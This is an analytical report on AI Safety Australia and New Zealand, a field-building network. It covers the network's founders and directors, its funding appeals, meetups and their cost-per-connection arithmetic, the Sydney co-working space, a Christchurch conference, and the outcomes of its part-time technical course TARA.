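# AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AISANZ): its history, programmes and policy links

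## What is AISANZ, and who has run and paid for it?

AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AISANZ) is a small non-profit network for people in the two countries who want to work on AI safety, which covers research, policy and organising meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It holds meetups and conferences, shares news of jobs and grants, and advises people considering a career change. Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos started it as a part-time project, and Michael Kerrison is its director as of 2026. Older documents shorten the name to AIS ANZ or AI Safety ANZ. The network is separate from Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

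People in the field call this kind of work field-building. Field-builders try to bring more people into a field and improve their skills through courses, events, advice and shared space, but leave most of the research to them. Some funders prefer the term "capacity building". *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing that advertises money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, lists community building and running organisations alongside research as desired skills.

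Much of the money and some of the people behind AISANZ come from effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and it counts advanced AI among the gravest dangers. In a 2026 request for travel grants, AISANZ described the organisers of its New Zealand conference as members of the effective altruism community and graduates of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety.

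### Why a region far from the laboratories would want one

The companies that build the most capable AI systems cluster around San Francisco and London, as do many of the organisations that study the dangers of AI. Someone in Brisbane or Wellington can read the same papers but is much less likely to meet a colleague by chance, find a mentor or hear early about a job. In August 2024 Kyriacos reported that two thirds of AI safety people in Australia and New Zealand often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected, and listed 16 other barriers to their impact. The figure comes from the person whose job was to fix the problem, but it is consistent with the region's distance from San Francisco and London.

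Distance also leads people to leave. The Sydney AI Safety Space, a co-working office that grew out of an AISANZ project, says it could fail if its community disperses to other cities, chiefly San Francisco. A regional network therefore has two conflicting aims. It helps people into jobs, many of which are overseas, but it needs enough of them to stay to sustain a local community. Kyriacos wanted both, and his proposals promised to connect people with opportunities "locally and globally" and to make Australia the Southern Hemisphere's hub for AI safety.

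According to New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy, the country's advantage lies in adopting AI well, since it cannot compete with the companies that develop the underlying models. AI Safety ANZ wants New Zealand to contribute to AI safety as well. It argues that a small country can move fast, citing New Zealand's three-year parliamentary terms, its easily reached members of Parliament, and its ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons within 30 days of the 2019 Christchurch attacks. It also points to the country's anti-nuclear record and its ties with both China and the West.

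The firearms law is the weaker precedent because it dealt with objects inside the country and followed a massacre. New Zealand can regulate how people there use AI, but it has little power over companies that train models in California. The nuclear precedent is closer because New Zealand had no nuclear weapons of its own and worked through treaties, although no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty that New Zealand ratified.

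### From helping one person to lowering the risk

The network's stated purpose has widened. Leong addressed *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, an early group page on a website for technical researchers, to people interested in preventing existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. By 2025, Kyriacos wrote in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* that the mission was to "grow and support a large, ambitious and influential local community" that works to prevent AI's most harmful effects. The programme in AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* is broader still, covering bias detection, education and productivity as well as bioterrorism and model evaluation. Nobody at the network has explained the change in print. It may reflect different audiences more than a change of mind, since a conference for officials and business people needs subjects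 they recognise.

Under this mission, Kyriacos set three goals for AISANZ: to expand and improve the pool of people able to do AI safety work, to build a community's infrastructure and contacts, and to bring about jobs, collaborations and organisations in the region that would not otherwise exist. Its activities followed the stages of a newcomer's involvement, first informing people about openings, then connecting them with one another, then helping them learn to do the work.

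The network's theory of change, the reasoning that links its work to safer AI, is roughly as follows. It finds able and interested people and helps them overcome obstacles to entering the field with advice, training and introductions. Once these people know each other, they learn from each other, start projects and organisations, and are less likely to drift away. Their technical knowledge informs policy positions, and a larger group has a stronger voice with governments at home and abroad. Having more capable people at work on the problem makes a good outcome more likely, which Kyriacos described as "a flourishing world where humans and AI coexist harmoniously".

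Several of those links are assumptions. The reasoning depends on AISANZ helping people who would not have entered the field on their own, and the third goal includes the condition that the new jobs and organisations would not otherwise exist. But the proposal contains no method for working out what would have happened without AISANZ, such as comparing the people it helped with similar people it did not.

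Training more people does little if nobody can hire them. Kyriacos knew of this problem by May 2024, the month he went full-time, when he publicly asked how comparable industries had dealt with the bottlenecks between being interested, being trained and being employed.

Another assumption is that employing people in AI safety lowers risk. Some safety research also makes AI systems more useful and so may speed up their development. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on grants by the fund that would soon pay Kyriacos, that the fund's managers often found it hard to decide whether to support such work. The last assumption is that a louder voice in Canberra or Wellington can influence the companies and governments that make the main decisions about frontier AI.

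The proposal's targets cover only the early steps. Kyriacos planned to count subscribers, attendance, contacts and moves into AI safety jobs, but nothing that happened after people took those jobs. Two of the three measures for the third goal, successful grant applications and job moves that the network had helped with, had no target yet. Kyriacos also warned that, as the only employee, he would have to choose between measuring the work and doing it.

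Funders disagree about how much this sort of gap matters. Zhang and colleagues recount an argument over US$99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a field-building non-profit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, supported the grant partly because good infrastructure work often helps people in diffuse ways that are hard to document, and because he had heard of many people who had benefited. Two managers who had studied the application were not convinced that it met the fund's standard. Some worried that the group was taking on too many projects, or that newcomers would get a poor first impression of the field. The fund made the grant, as it tends to when one manager is very keen and the others are neutral. Habryka's argument would support funding AISANZ, but the worry about too many projects would also apply, since one employee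 was running meetups in six cities, online events, a careers conference, a newsletter and advice calls.

### The part-time years

The 2025 appeal gives two different starting dates. In the opening summary, Kyriacos wrote that he and Leong ran the network part-time from 2022 to April 2024, normally for less than 10 hours a week between them. The later record of achievements lists a first phase, from 2021 to 2023, in which the two of them ran it.

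Older sources do not settle the matter. Leong's undated page for the national group names him as the only organiser. It lists local groups in Sydney and Melbourne but not Brisbane, where Kyriacos says a chapter opened during the first phase, so the page may well come from those years. *AI Safety Sydney* also lists Leong as the only organiser and links to the national Facebook group and mailing list. The dates would fit if Leong started alone in 2021 and Kyriacos joined the next year. However, no source states this, and the wording of the track record counts against it because it credits both men with the whole phase.

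In the part-time years, the two founders mostly experimented. Kyriacos says they tried more than 15 kinds of event, from casual meetups to "unconferences", where participants set the agenda on the day. They also held two retreats, ran some discussion courses and opened chapters in Melbourne and Brisbane.

### A full-time director

In May 2024 Kyriacos became the network's full-time director, on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund that lasted until May 2025. The fund, which was linked to effective altruism, backed many individuals and small projects, a good number of them in AI safety. In the 11 months to the end of March 2024, it paid out US$5.36 million to 141 grantees, an average of about US$38,000 each, and approved roughly one application in five, as Zhang and colleagues reported. Kyriacos does not state the size of his grant in his appeal.

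Yanni Kyriacos came to the job from marketing. His profile on Manifund, a website where projects publish funding proposals, lists 14 years in marketing, product and community work, including a period as head of marketing and growth at Spark Wave. He was AISANZ's only employee, and he built a team of 12 volunteers who coordinated meetups, edited the newsletter and helped plan a technical course.

Leong left the leadership around this time. Kyriacos said he had "moved on to other interests", but Leong still describes his work as building the AI safety movement in Australia and New Zealand, and in December 2025 he was advertising a Sydney AI Safety Fellowship for 2026.

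Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, was also an outside adviser to the network and a donor. Early in 2025 Kidd, an Australian citizen, fully funded a request for AISANZ's co-working space, because the sum was small and the network urgently needed it to secure the office for two months. In his note on Manifund he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AISANZ and had spoken without a fee at its careers conference. As an adviser he knew the work well, but his donation is weaker evidence of its quality than a stranger's would be.

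### The 2025 appeal

When the grant was about to end, Kyriacos published an urgent appeal for US$121,070 to fund AISANZ for 12 more months. The appeal reports results up to 27 March 2025. Kyriacos wrote that AISANZ would have to stop its full-time operations and rely on volunteers if it didn't receive the money within two months.

The budget allocated US$96,000 (79 per cent) to the director's salary and US$25,070 to marketing and operations, including a 20 per cent margin for unexpected costs. The salary was AU$150,000 before rounding. Kyriacos compared it with salaries of AU$150,000 to AU$200,000 for equivalent corporate jobs in Australia, and with advertised posts at AI safety and related organisations abroad, which paid from US$70,000 for a junior operations role to US$180,000 for a senior one.

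He mainly argued that the network had grown much faster under a full-time director than under two part-time ones, and that more staff would multiply growth again. The claim about past growth is credible, since a full working week is several times the hours the founders had put in. The prediction about more staff is based on a single change from part-time to full-time leadership, at a time when public interest in AI was rising anyway.

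There is no sign that anyone funded the appeal through Manifund. A copy of the site from September 2025 lists it among Yanni Kyriacos's projects, as *Critical Funding to Maintain Growth of Australia's AI Safety Community*, but shows no payment for it. More than a year later, his account still recorded only two project donations, both from before the appeal: US$14,901 for the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course, and US$5,167 for the co-working space. Manifund returns pledges when a project misses its minimum, so the account would not show those pledges, or any donations made directly to the network.

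### Kerrison, Humphrey and the money since

AI Safety ANZ eventually received money for salaries from another source, under another director. In its 2026 request, it named Michael Kerrison as director and credited him with securing "foundational funding" from Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It gave the amount as "over 100K for 1.5 years", for salaries and overheads, without stating the currency. If the amount was just over US$100,000, it comes to about US$67,000 a year, a little more than half the annual rate Kyriacos had asked for. It would be less in Australian or New Zealand dollars. The credit to Kerrison suggests that the money came from a new application rather than a late response to the 2025 appeal, but neither the funder nor the network has said which.

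No source gives a date for the handover. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* quoted Kyriacos as director in March 2025, and his grant ended in May. His Manifund profile still listed him as director in late 2026, long after others had taken over, so it doesn't help date the change. By mid-2026, the Sydney AI Safety Space was describing its time under Kyriacos and AISANZ as a "previous iteration" and naming him and Zac Broeren as the people who run TARA. The handover therefore happened between the spring of 2025 and early 2026. There is no record of whether AISANZ spent part of that time as the volunteer-only body Kyriacos had warned of.

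Emma Humphrey leads the network's work in New Zealand from Christchurch, on a part-time salary. According to her Sessionize speaker profile, she trained in physics and mathematics and spent four years on AI projects for the British Home Office, including work to counter algorithmic bias in hiring. AI Safety ANZ reports that in six months she held more than 60 meetings with academics and policy people and built a Christchurch community of over 350 from nothing. She and Kerrison are the named hosts of the 2026 conference.

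Those two are the only paid staff identified in the network's 2026 documents, and no later source shows whether the number had changed by December. AISANZ's legal form is also unclear. The 2026 request calls it a non-profit, but neither that request nor the 2025 appeal lists a company number, a charity registration or a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that holds money for a smaller project). The Sydney AI Safety Space has its own directors and a fiscal sponsor, the charity Good Ancestors.

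AISANZ may need to raise money again soon. The 2026 request lists the Coefficient Giving grant among funds raised in the previous 12 months. If the year and a half it covers began when the grant arrived, the money will run out between late 2026 and late 2027. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that the fund that paid for the first full-time year has shut, and that its managers have opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* dates that launch to August 2026.

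## What does the network offer its members, and what do its figures show?

In his 2025 appeal, Kyriacos put the newsletter and online groups under "inform", and the meetups, online networking, yearly conference and shared office under "connect". He put career advice, help with grant applications, introductions to collaborators and courses under "grow". Almost all the figures for these services come from Kyriacos and stop in March 2025. Most measure attendance, and few measure what people did afterwards.

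### News and online groups

The newsletter, LinkedIn page and Facebook groups carry news of local and remote jobs, courses, events and grants. They also carry success stories, which Kyriacos hoped would make a career in AI safety feel within reach. The audience grew on every channel during his first 11 months as full-time director, according to figures he gave in the appeal and in a slightly earlier request for money for the co-working space.

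| Channel | May 2024 | Early 2025 | 27 March 2025 | Target for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | 118 | 401 | 454 | 966 |
| LinkedIn followers | 0 | 496 | 749 | 2,000 |
| Facebook group members | 478 | 650+ | 700+ | 789 |

The Facebook group seems to have grown more slowly after Kyriacos became full-time director. He reported 294 members at the end of the part-time phase in 2023 and 478 when he went full-time the following May. If both numbers are right, the group gained about 45 members a month just before he went full-time and about 20 a month afterwards. The newsletter figures better support the claim that growth sped up under a full-time director, since it had 118 subscribers at both dates and then nearly quadrupled. Kyriacos didn't report how many readers applied for anything they saw in it.

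### Meetups and the price of a connection

The monthly meetups are the easiest way to get involved. Melbourne's began at the Clyde Hotel on 27 August 2024, and a user called dual-salmon shared the invitation with the campaign group PauseAI in a post titled *Melbourne, Australia*. Newcomers didn't need any prior knowledge, and nobody had to drink alcohol. Two volunteers put up signs with their names so that people could find them. In each city, volunteers booked the venues, paid for the food and greeted people, and Kyriacos reimbursed them.

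He measured the result in connections, meaning pairs of people who had met at an event. Nobody counted the pairs. In a forum post from early 2025, Kyriacos estimated them from attendance, as follows:

- Five cities had each held a meetup every month for eight months, which makes 40 meetups.
- About ten people came to each one and half of them were new, so 200 newcomers had come in all.
- Each newcomer made three new contacts, which gives 600 connections.
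- Food and drink cost $75 a meetup, or $3,000, and marketing cost $600. Dividing $3,600 by 600 gives $6 per connection.

In the appeal, Kyriacos reported more than 350 people in six cities over nine months, and more than 700 connections at no more than $6 each. That is about two connections per person, so he had lowered his guess from three while the number of people had risen by 150. The total cost was still $3,600 (presumably in US dollars, like the rest of his budget), or about US$5.14 per connection.

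The new attendance figure is hard to reconcile with the old cost figure. At one meetup a month, six cities could have held at most 54 in nine months. Five newcomers at each would make 270 people, or 300 if everyone at each city's first meetup was new. Both totals are lower than the new figure, so later meetups must have been larger or drawn more newcomers. At $75 each, 54 meetups would have cost $4,050 before marketing. The $3,600 appears to be carried over from the earlier calculation.

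There is also a problem of double counting. If 350 people each meet two others from the same group, they form 350 pairs, because every pair uses up one contact from each of two people. For 700 pairs, the average person has to meet four. Kyriacos's total would still hold if he meant that each newcomer met two people who had come before, and left out the contacts the regulars gained in the process. He didn't specify. The cost per connection depends heavily on these choices, even with the US$3,600 taken as correct:

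| Assumption for 350 people | Connections | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Three contacts per person, all counted | 1,050 | US$3.43 |
| Two contacts per person, all counted (the appeal's total) | 700 | US$5.14 |
| Two contacts per person, each pair counted once | 350 | US$10.29 |
| One contact per person, each pair counted once | 175 | US$20.57 |

None of these prices includes anyone's time. At the salary Kyriacos proposed for the following year, a tenth of his working hours over nine months would be worth US$7,200, twice the total he counted. Even so, the meetups were cheap. The value of a connection is a more important uncertainty, since the word covers both a five-minute chat and the start of a working partnership.

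In the co-working request, Kyriacos reported earlier, smaller figures of more than 50 attendees a month and more than 160 different participants across five cities. He also gave "160+" as the attendance at the Sydney meetups alone over 12 months. Both can be true only if the Sydney figure includes repeat visits or the two periods differ considerably. His targets for the next year were at least ten people per city each month and seven active cities, which meant keeping attendance where it was and adding one city.

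### Online networking and sessions with hiring managers

Online networking sessions were for people who lived too far apart to meet in person. Kyriacos deliberately gave the first trial little publicity, and 18 of the 22 people who signed up attended. By March 2025 the monthly series had run four sessions with 43 attendees, about 11 a session, and a satisfaction rate of 76 per cent. The platform cost US$200.

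Kyriacos estimated that these sessions had produced 110 to 215 connections, at US$0.93 to US$1.82 each. The higher total equals five contacts for each of the 43 attendees. Counting each pair once would halve that to about 108, close to his lower total, so he seems to have allowed here for the double counting he ignored at the meetups. For the next 12 months, he wanted at least 80 different attendees, with 80 per cent of those surveyed expecting to return.

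A second online series, Ask the Hiring Manager, let job seekers question the people who would read their applications. The session with LawAI, which works on AI law, had 14 live attendees and 31 viewings of the recording. The session with SPAR, a part-time research programme with mentors, had five live attendees and 58 viewings. Satisfaction averaged 78 per cent, and Kyriacos said the series had helped one candidate reach a work trial at an organisation called Sage. He also said the LawAI session had contributed to more than 65 applications from the region. Since that session had only 45 live attendances and viewings combined, many of the applicants probably heard about the jobs some other way.

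He ended the series because it took too much of his time. This was a pity, as it was one of the few services where he could link an event to a job application. The recordings had also reached far more people than the live sessions, with little extra effort.

### Career calls and the 2024 conference

Kyriacos held about 75 advice and planning calls in ten months. Around 45 were about careers, 17 about volunteering or joining the community, and 13 about possible partnerships. He averaged roughly one career call a week, which was also his target for the following year. He intended to check after six and 12 months how many callers had moved into AI safety work, but had no results to report in the appeal. He also gave no count of the grant applications he had helped with.

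The largest event of the period was a careers conference in Sydney in late 2024, which had 15 speakers and sold out four and a half weeks early. Kyriacos put attendance at 57 in one document and "55+" in another. The 90 attendees mentioned in the co-working request went to a different event, the AI Safety Forum, which the Sydney research organisation Gradient Institute ran in November 2024. Leong and staff from EA Australia and Good Ancestors helped Kyriacos organise the careers conference, and Kyriacos wrote that it would have been "insane to start" without this wider network. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos planned to repeat the conference every November so that interested attendees could start the course in February.

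The conference had a recommendation score of 88.8 per cent, which could mean that about nine in ten respondents would recommend it or that their average rating was about 8.9 out of ten. Kyriacos did not report how many people answered. *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective* (Bishop and Castaing, 2025) reports an average of 8.3 out of ten for a gathering of effective altruists in Christchurch the next year, based on replies from only 28 of 70 participants. People who enjoyed an event are probably more likely to fill in the form, so a score without a response rate is hard to interpret.

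Kyriacos aimed to have more than a quarter of the conference's attendees in AI safety roles within 12 months and more than half within 24. For the 57 people who attended in 2024, that would mean at least 15 by late 2025 and 29 by late 2026. AISANZ has not published a follow-up.

### From the Sydney AI Safety Hub to the Sydney AI Safety Space

The Sydney AI Safety Hub opened in March 2025 with eight desks in the Sydney Knowledge Hub, a University of Sydney centre for commercialising research. The landlord offered to cover half the running costs and spend about $100,000 fitting out an empty room, and it let the AI safety groups decide who could join. Kyriacos needed US$31,002 for a full year and asked for US$5,167 to hold the space for two months while two larger funders considered applications. He first invited five organisations, including Gradient Institute and the AI safety company Harmony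 Intelligence, and planned to later admit independent researchers, academics and people changing careers.

Ryan Kidd, the unpaid AISANZ adviser who paid the whole sum, gave further reasons in his donor's note on Kyriacos's request. He wrote that his programme, MATS, had accepted about 12 Australians, about 4 per cent of its alumni, and that they had done well. He thought highly of Kyriacos's marketing and operations skills. He also thought that people at the Hub might help Australia set up an AI safety institute and play a part in treaties between larger powers. He pointed to offices elsewhere that had housed young organisations, including Constellation in Berkeley, where the evaluation group METR had worked, and the London office where Apollo Research had started.

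Kidd thought two months' rent would solve nothing unless a larger funder followed. He also worried that Sydney might not have enough strong researchers or new organisations to fill an office. The University of Sydney ranked 69th in the world for computer science and, as far as he knew, had no dedicated AI safety group, whereas Canberra and Melbourne each had a relevant university lab. This is a fair objection to his own comparison with Berkeley and London, which had many more people to draw on before they had offices.

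Kyriacos set first-year targets of at least 30 different members, 100 connections, use of half to three quarters of the available desk days, and at least five projects or job changes that would not have happened otherwise. AISANZ did not run the office long enough to test these targets. The present Sydney AI Safety Space, directed by Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren, received $38,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund around 17 June 2025. In mid-2026 its directors wrote that it had been running for a little over a year, so the change probably came about three months after the Hub opened. The Space now occupies part of a building called Broad Church in the inner suburb of Chippendale.

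The Sydney AI Safety Space said in a funding appeal that its membership rose from ten in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026, but the appeal's budget is based on more than 20 members, with an average of eight desks occupied. The Space began keeping detailed records of use only in the second quarter of 2026. Its users include staff of Harmony Intelligence, the research organisation FAR.AI and Australia's AI Safety Institute, as well as students and engineers hoping to enter the field. Jay and Broeren, both volunteers, have also lent the office to TARA, the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship and a hackathon.

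They expected to spend about US$56,000 on office space over the next 12 months. About US$14,000 of that was to come from members' fees, although they call the space free. They had US$33,000 and asked for at least US$20,000 more to stay open until July 2027, or US$86,000 to add a part-time manager and up to 12 grants of AU$6,000 for people starting projects. Brayden McLean, one earlier donor, gave $10,000 around June 2026. Someone named McLean from the AI developer Anthropic had also answered questions at an event there.

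The directors worry about growing too fast as well as about a shortage of people. Most members are technical and take the prospect of AI surpassing humans very seriously, and a rush of newcomers could make the conversation shallower and drive experienced members away. But AISANZ also wants its pub meetups to be open to anyone.

### How much credit for Lyptus Research?

The directors' best evidence that the Sydney AI Safety Space matters is Lyptus Research, a small Sydney group that measures what AI systems can do in cyberattacks. Sean Peters, Jack Payne and Slava Chalnev were each working independently at the Space before they began working together. Jay, who sits on the Lyptus board, was also working independently there. The Space therefore takes "some credit" for bringing the group together.

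Lyptus Research published its first major study, *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, in April 2026. METR had developed a way to measure an AI system's ability by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete. Peters and his colleagues applied this method to hacking, using ten security professionals for the human comparison. In a later request for US$100,000, Lyptus said it had overspent the two grants, totalling US$73,000, that funded the study. Joel Becker of METR, who had recommended those grants, praised the study's care and compared it favourably with similar work by Britain's AI Security Institute. He also thought the newest models would probably solve all of the tasks, and wanted Lyptus to build much harder ones. He recommended the full US$100,000 and later another US$50,000.

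A knowledgeable funder rates the group highly, but how much credit the office deserves is harder to judge. The funding request does not mention the Space, and the claim that it deserves "some credit" comes from people who were raising money for it, one of them a member of the Lyptus board. Payne had also taken TARA, and in a community this small he and the others might have met another way. Still, three people could plausibly find out that they work well together by sharing an office for months, and "some credit" is a modest claim. AISANZ itself deserves less credit than the Space. It opened the first office and ran the first TARA course, but other people were running the Space by the time Peters received his first grant in September 2025.

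### The city groups and Christchurch in 2026

Meetups continued after Kyriacos stopped being director. The Sydney AI Safety Space supports monthly meetups in Sydney, and a newer group in Perth has arranged informal lunches at Curtin University. AI Safety Melbourne offers dinners, talks, discussions and hackathons, and its members also write submissions to government. AISANZ still runs online events. It held a panel to explain a parliamentary inquiry into AI before submissions closed in September 2026, and 26 people went to a screening in Chippendale, according to the Space's *Sydney Watch Party*.

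The busiest new group is in Christchurch. Emma Humphrey founded it after the city's 2025 effective altruism summit, which Bishop and Castaing credit with prompting the launch. AI Safety ANZ reports that the group held more than 25 events in six months, but gives no attendance figures. The group has about 350 members, but this can't be compared with the 350 people who came to meetups in six cities under Kyriacos, because membership doesn't measure attendance.

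Humphrey and Kerrison used that group as the base for the first AI Safety New Zealand Conference. They planned it for a weekend at EPIC, an innovation centre in central Christchurch. The first day was for lectures, films and short talks, and the second for roundtables on New Zealand's own problems, with an unconference in the afternoon. AI Safety ANZ asked people to apply for a place and had a committee review the applications, partly to keep out sales pitches. It advertised tickets for both days at NZ$200, or NZ$100 for academics.

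Early ticket sales were slow. About a month after launch, 13 people had signed up, bringing in NZ$1,970, while AISANZ was putting NZ$4,900 into the venue, insurance and tickets for speakers and volunteers. The organisers also wanted US$5,000 in travel grants to bring 16 people from other parts of the country, including master's students, officials and the head of security at Trade Me, an online marketplace. They warned in AI Safety ANZ's *Travel grants for New Zealand's inaugural AI Safety Conference* that without the grants the event would be mostly a "Christchurch-only" academic meetup. By early May 2026 nobody had offered money through the page.

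The only specific date for the conference, 12 July 2026, comes from an automated events list, the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker. That was a Sunday, which fits the weekend format, but the entry wrongly names BlueDot as the organiser, so the date may also be wrong. AISANZ has not published the final attendance or the programme as it ran. The organisers' measures of success were two research papers across institutions within six months, a new academic working group and a formal briefing to a body such as the business ministry. They planned to survey attendees six to 12 months after the conference, which would be January 2027 at the earliest if the July date is right.

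## What courses has it run, and what became of the participants?

The network's first courses consisted mostly of reading and discussion. On the first weekend of December 2022, Leong and Jay Bailey ran an Alignment Bootcamp for people with no technical background. A host introduced each topic, such as when advanced AI might arrive, and participants read about it on their own before discussing it in groups. AI Safety ANZ held most of the bootcamp online, with meetups in Sydney and Melbourne.

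An online summer programme followed from 16 January to 16 February 2023. It was for people who had already taken an introductory course or read a book on AI safety, and required at least four and a half hours a week. Small teams researched a new topic each week, then presented or debated it. One week covered how suddenly AI might improve, and another covered OpenAI and the risk that safety work speeds up AI development as a side effect. AI Safety ANZ listed Leong as the main organiser and Kyriacos as a consultant.

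In his 2025 appeal, Kyriacos counted at least three introductory courses during the part-time years, but did not say how many people attended or what careers they went on to. Records are far better for TARA, a part-time course that began in March 2025 and taught people to build and test AI models themselves.

### What held technical people back

TARA grew out of about 35 hour-long interviews that Kyriacos held in 2024 with people in the region who worked in AI safety or wanted to. He published his questions in *If you're an AI Safety movement builder consider asking your members these questions*. He asked them about their plans, then about their biggest difficulties with education, contacts and work, and then about the difficulties they thought others had. He had also drafted questions about which programmes would help, but had not yet asked them. He therefore learned much more about obstacles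 than about demand for a weekend course.

Kyriacos grouped the answers into 15 barriers and asked people to rate each from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Of the 37 respondents, 17 already worked in AI safety. He gave separate results for the 21 on a technical path in *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*. Their ten highest barriers were as follows:

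| Barrier for technical respondents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 |
| Lack of well-paid local jobs | 2.81 |
| Not knowing how much they needed to learn | 2.55 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.50 |
| Difficulty making and following a career plan | 2.50 |
| Lack of good local training | 2.33 |
| Difficulty finding their way around funders | 2.30 |
| Not knowing where their skills fit | 2.25 |
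| Lack of strong local networks | 2.15 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 |

In his proposal for TARA, Kyriacos called the 21 people "high-prospect technical talent" and said the course would address five of their top ten barriers. A weekend course can most obviously provide mentorship, feedback, local training, contacts and collaborators, but it can do little about the shortage of local jobs, the second-ranked barrier.

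The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) already taught the same skills, but full-time and in the United Kingdom. Someone in Melbourne would have to get into a selective course, take about a month off work and travel there, and would still come home without a local group to work with. Kyriacos considered running a similar bootcamp in Australia, but estimated that flights and housing would make it five to ten times as expensive.

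The survey gives more support for a local course than for a part-time one. Technical respondents rated financial limits, including unpaid time off to study, at an average of 1.90, which put that barrier 12th out of 15. Governance and policy respondents rated it 2.92, but TARA was not for them. Ryan Kidd, who funded the course, had better evidence for the weekend format. Several Australian students and software engineers had convinced him that some people wanted ARENA's training but could not leave work for a month. Kyriacos warned that he had no training in social science or statistics and that his survey would contain errors.

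### Fourteen Saturdays

The first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing organised it with Kyriacos, and Dan Wilhelm taught remotely as the paid teaching assistant. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes how the course worked.

Participants met from 9:30 am to 5 pm each Saturday. After an hour's lecture they worked through programming exercises in pairs, covering roughly one day of the ARENA course each week. Outside the project phase, they also studied alone for an average of three hours and 25 minutes a week. Their total of about 11 hours a week was near the bottom of the 10 to 15 hours Kyriacos had planned.

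After an optional preparation week, the course had four parts:

- **Weeks 1–3** covered the basics of machine learning, including neural networks and how to train them.
- **Weeks 4–8** covered transformers, the design behind most language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts inside a model are doing.
- **Weeks 9–11** covered evaluations, or how to design tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.
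- **Weeks 12–14** were for a project of the participant's own.

ARENA's full curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays at this pace. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Several participants asked for it afterwards, and the organisers put it back on the list of topics for 2026. Each week, participants rated how confident they were that they could explain the material. Their ratings were lowest in week 8, when they studied a small model trained on the board game Othello. These self-ratings are weak support for the organisers' claim that TARA kept at least 70 per cent of the quality of intensive courses.

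Participants worked with a different partner each week so they would meet the whole group and see other ways of learning. But some found that a partner with much more or less experience slowed them down, and some pairs were not fully engaged.

The organisers also took an AU$150 bond from each participant. They returned AU$165 to anyone who attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and completed a project. If the two people who dropped out lost their bonds, that AU$300 would have covered the AU$285 in bonuses for the 19 who finished.

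Participants had to present their projects, and the organisers encouraged them to publish a blog post or code. Some added tests to a public collection of AI evaluations. Others studied whether language models plan ahead, or how accurately a model can assess its own abilities. Broeren used linear probes, simple tools that read information from a model's internal activity, to investigate and alter how a chess-playing model worked.

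### The 2025 results and the targets

The organisers received 46 applications in about seven weeks and accepted 21 people, without interviews. Nineteen finished, and all 19 answered the final survey. These results compare with Kyriacos's late-2024 targets as follows:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 participants | 21 |
| At least 80% finish | 90% (19 of 21) |
| Satisfaction above 4 out of 5 | 9.43 out of 10 for willingness to recommend; all 19 very or extremely satisfied with the management |
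| More than 25% of projects good enough to publish | Two pieces of research published within about six months |
| More than 50% in AI safety roles within 12 months | 9 of 15 graduates traced had a role or a fellowship |

The high average recommendation score excludes the two people who dropped out, but it would still be about 8.5 even if both had given the course zero. Seven participants thought the course was about the right length, seven thought it was a little too long and five thought it was a little too short.

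The project target is harder to judge because a good project may never be published. Two published pieces from 19 finishers is about 11 per cent. By March 2025 Kyriacos had also set a much easier target, that 70 per cent of students submit a project. Students had to submit one to finish the course or recover the bond, so any round that met its completion target would also meet this one.

Fifteen of the 19 people who finished the course said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before, six of them much more. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult. The course may still have helped that person by saving them from a career change that would have gone badly. When the organisers advertised the 2026 course, they said 89 per cent of participants were more motivated. Fifteen of 19 is 79 per cent, and they did not explain the difference.

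### Where the graduates went

By September 2025, about three months after the course, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles as a result of their projects. Another was writing a paper based on a project about removing knowledge of biological weapons from a language model. About six months after the course, the organisers reported that 29 per cent had won places on competitive fellowships and 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles. They did not say how many people had replied or whether the two groups overlapped.

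The 12-month figure appeared in mid-2026, in an advertisement for the next course. The organisers had traced 15 of the 2025 graduates, and nine of them (60 per cent) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Kyriacos's target of 50 per cent was for roles alone, so this figure doesn't show that it was met. A fellowship is often a few months of supervised research, sometimes part-time, and may not lead to a job.

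The rate also leaves out four of the 19 finishers. If none of them made such a move, it falls to 47 per cent, and if all four did, it rises to 68 per cent. The nine people known to have made one are 43 per cent of everyone who started. The result is still encouraging for a course held on Saturdays, particularly as many participants already had jobs or degrees to finish, but the organisers have not shown that TARA met its main target.

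It is also unclear how many of the nine would have done the same without TARA. On average, participants put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent, and nine of the 19 put theirs at 30 per cent or less. The organisers took this as proof that the structure was essential. But the average implies that about eight of the 19 would have completed the ARENA curriculum without TARA, and that curriculum is longer than the one TARA taught. People are poor judges of what they would have done, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

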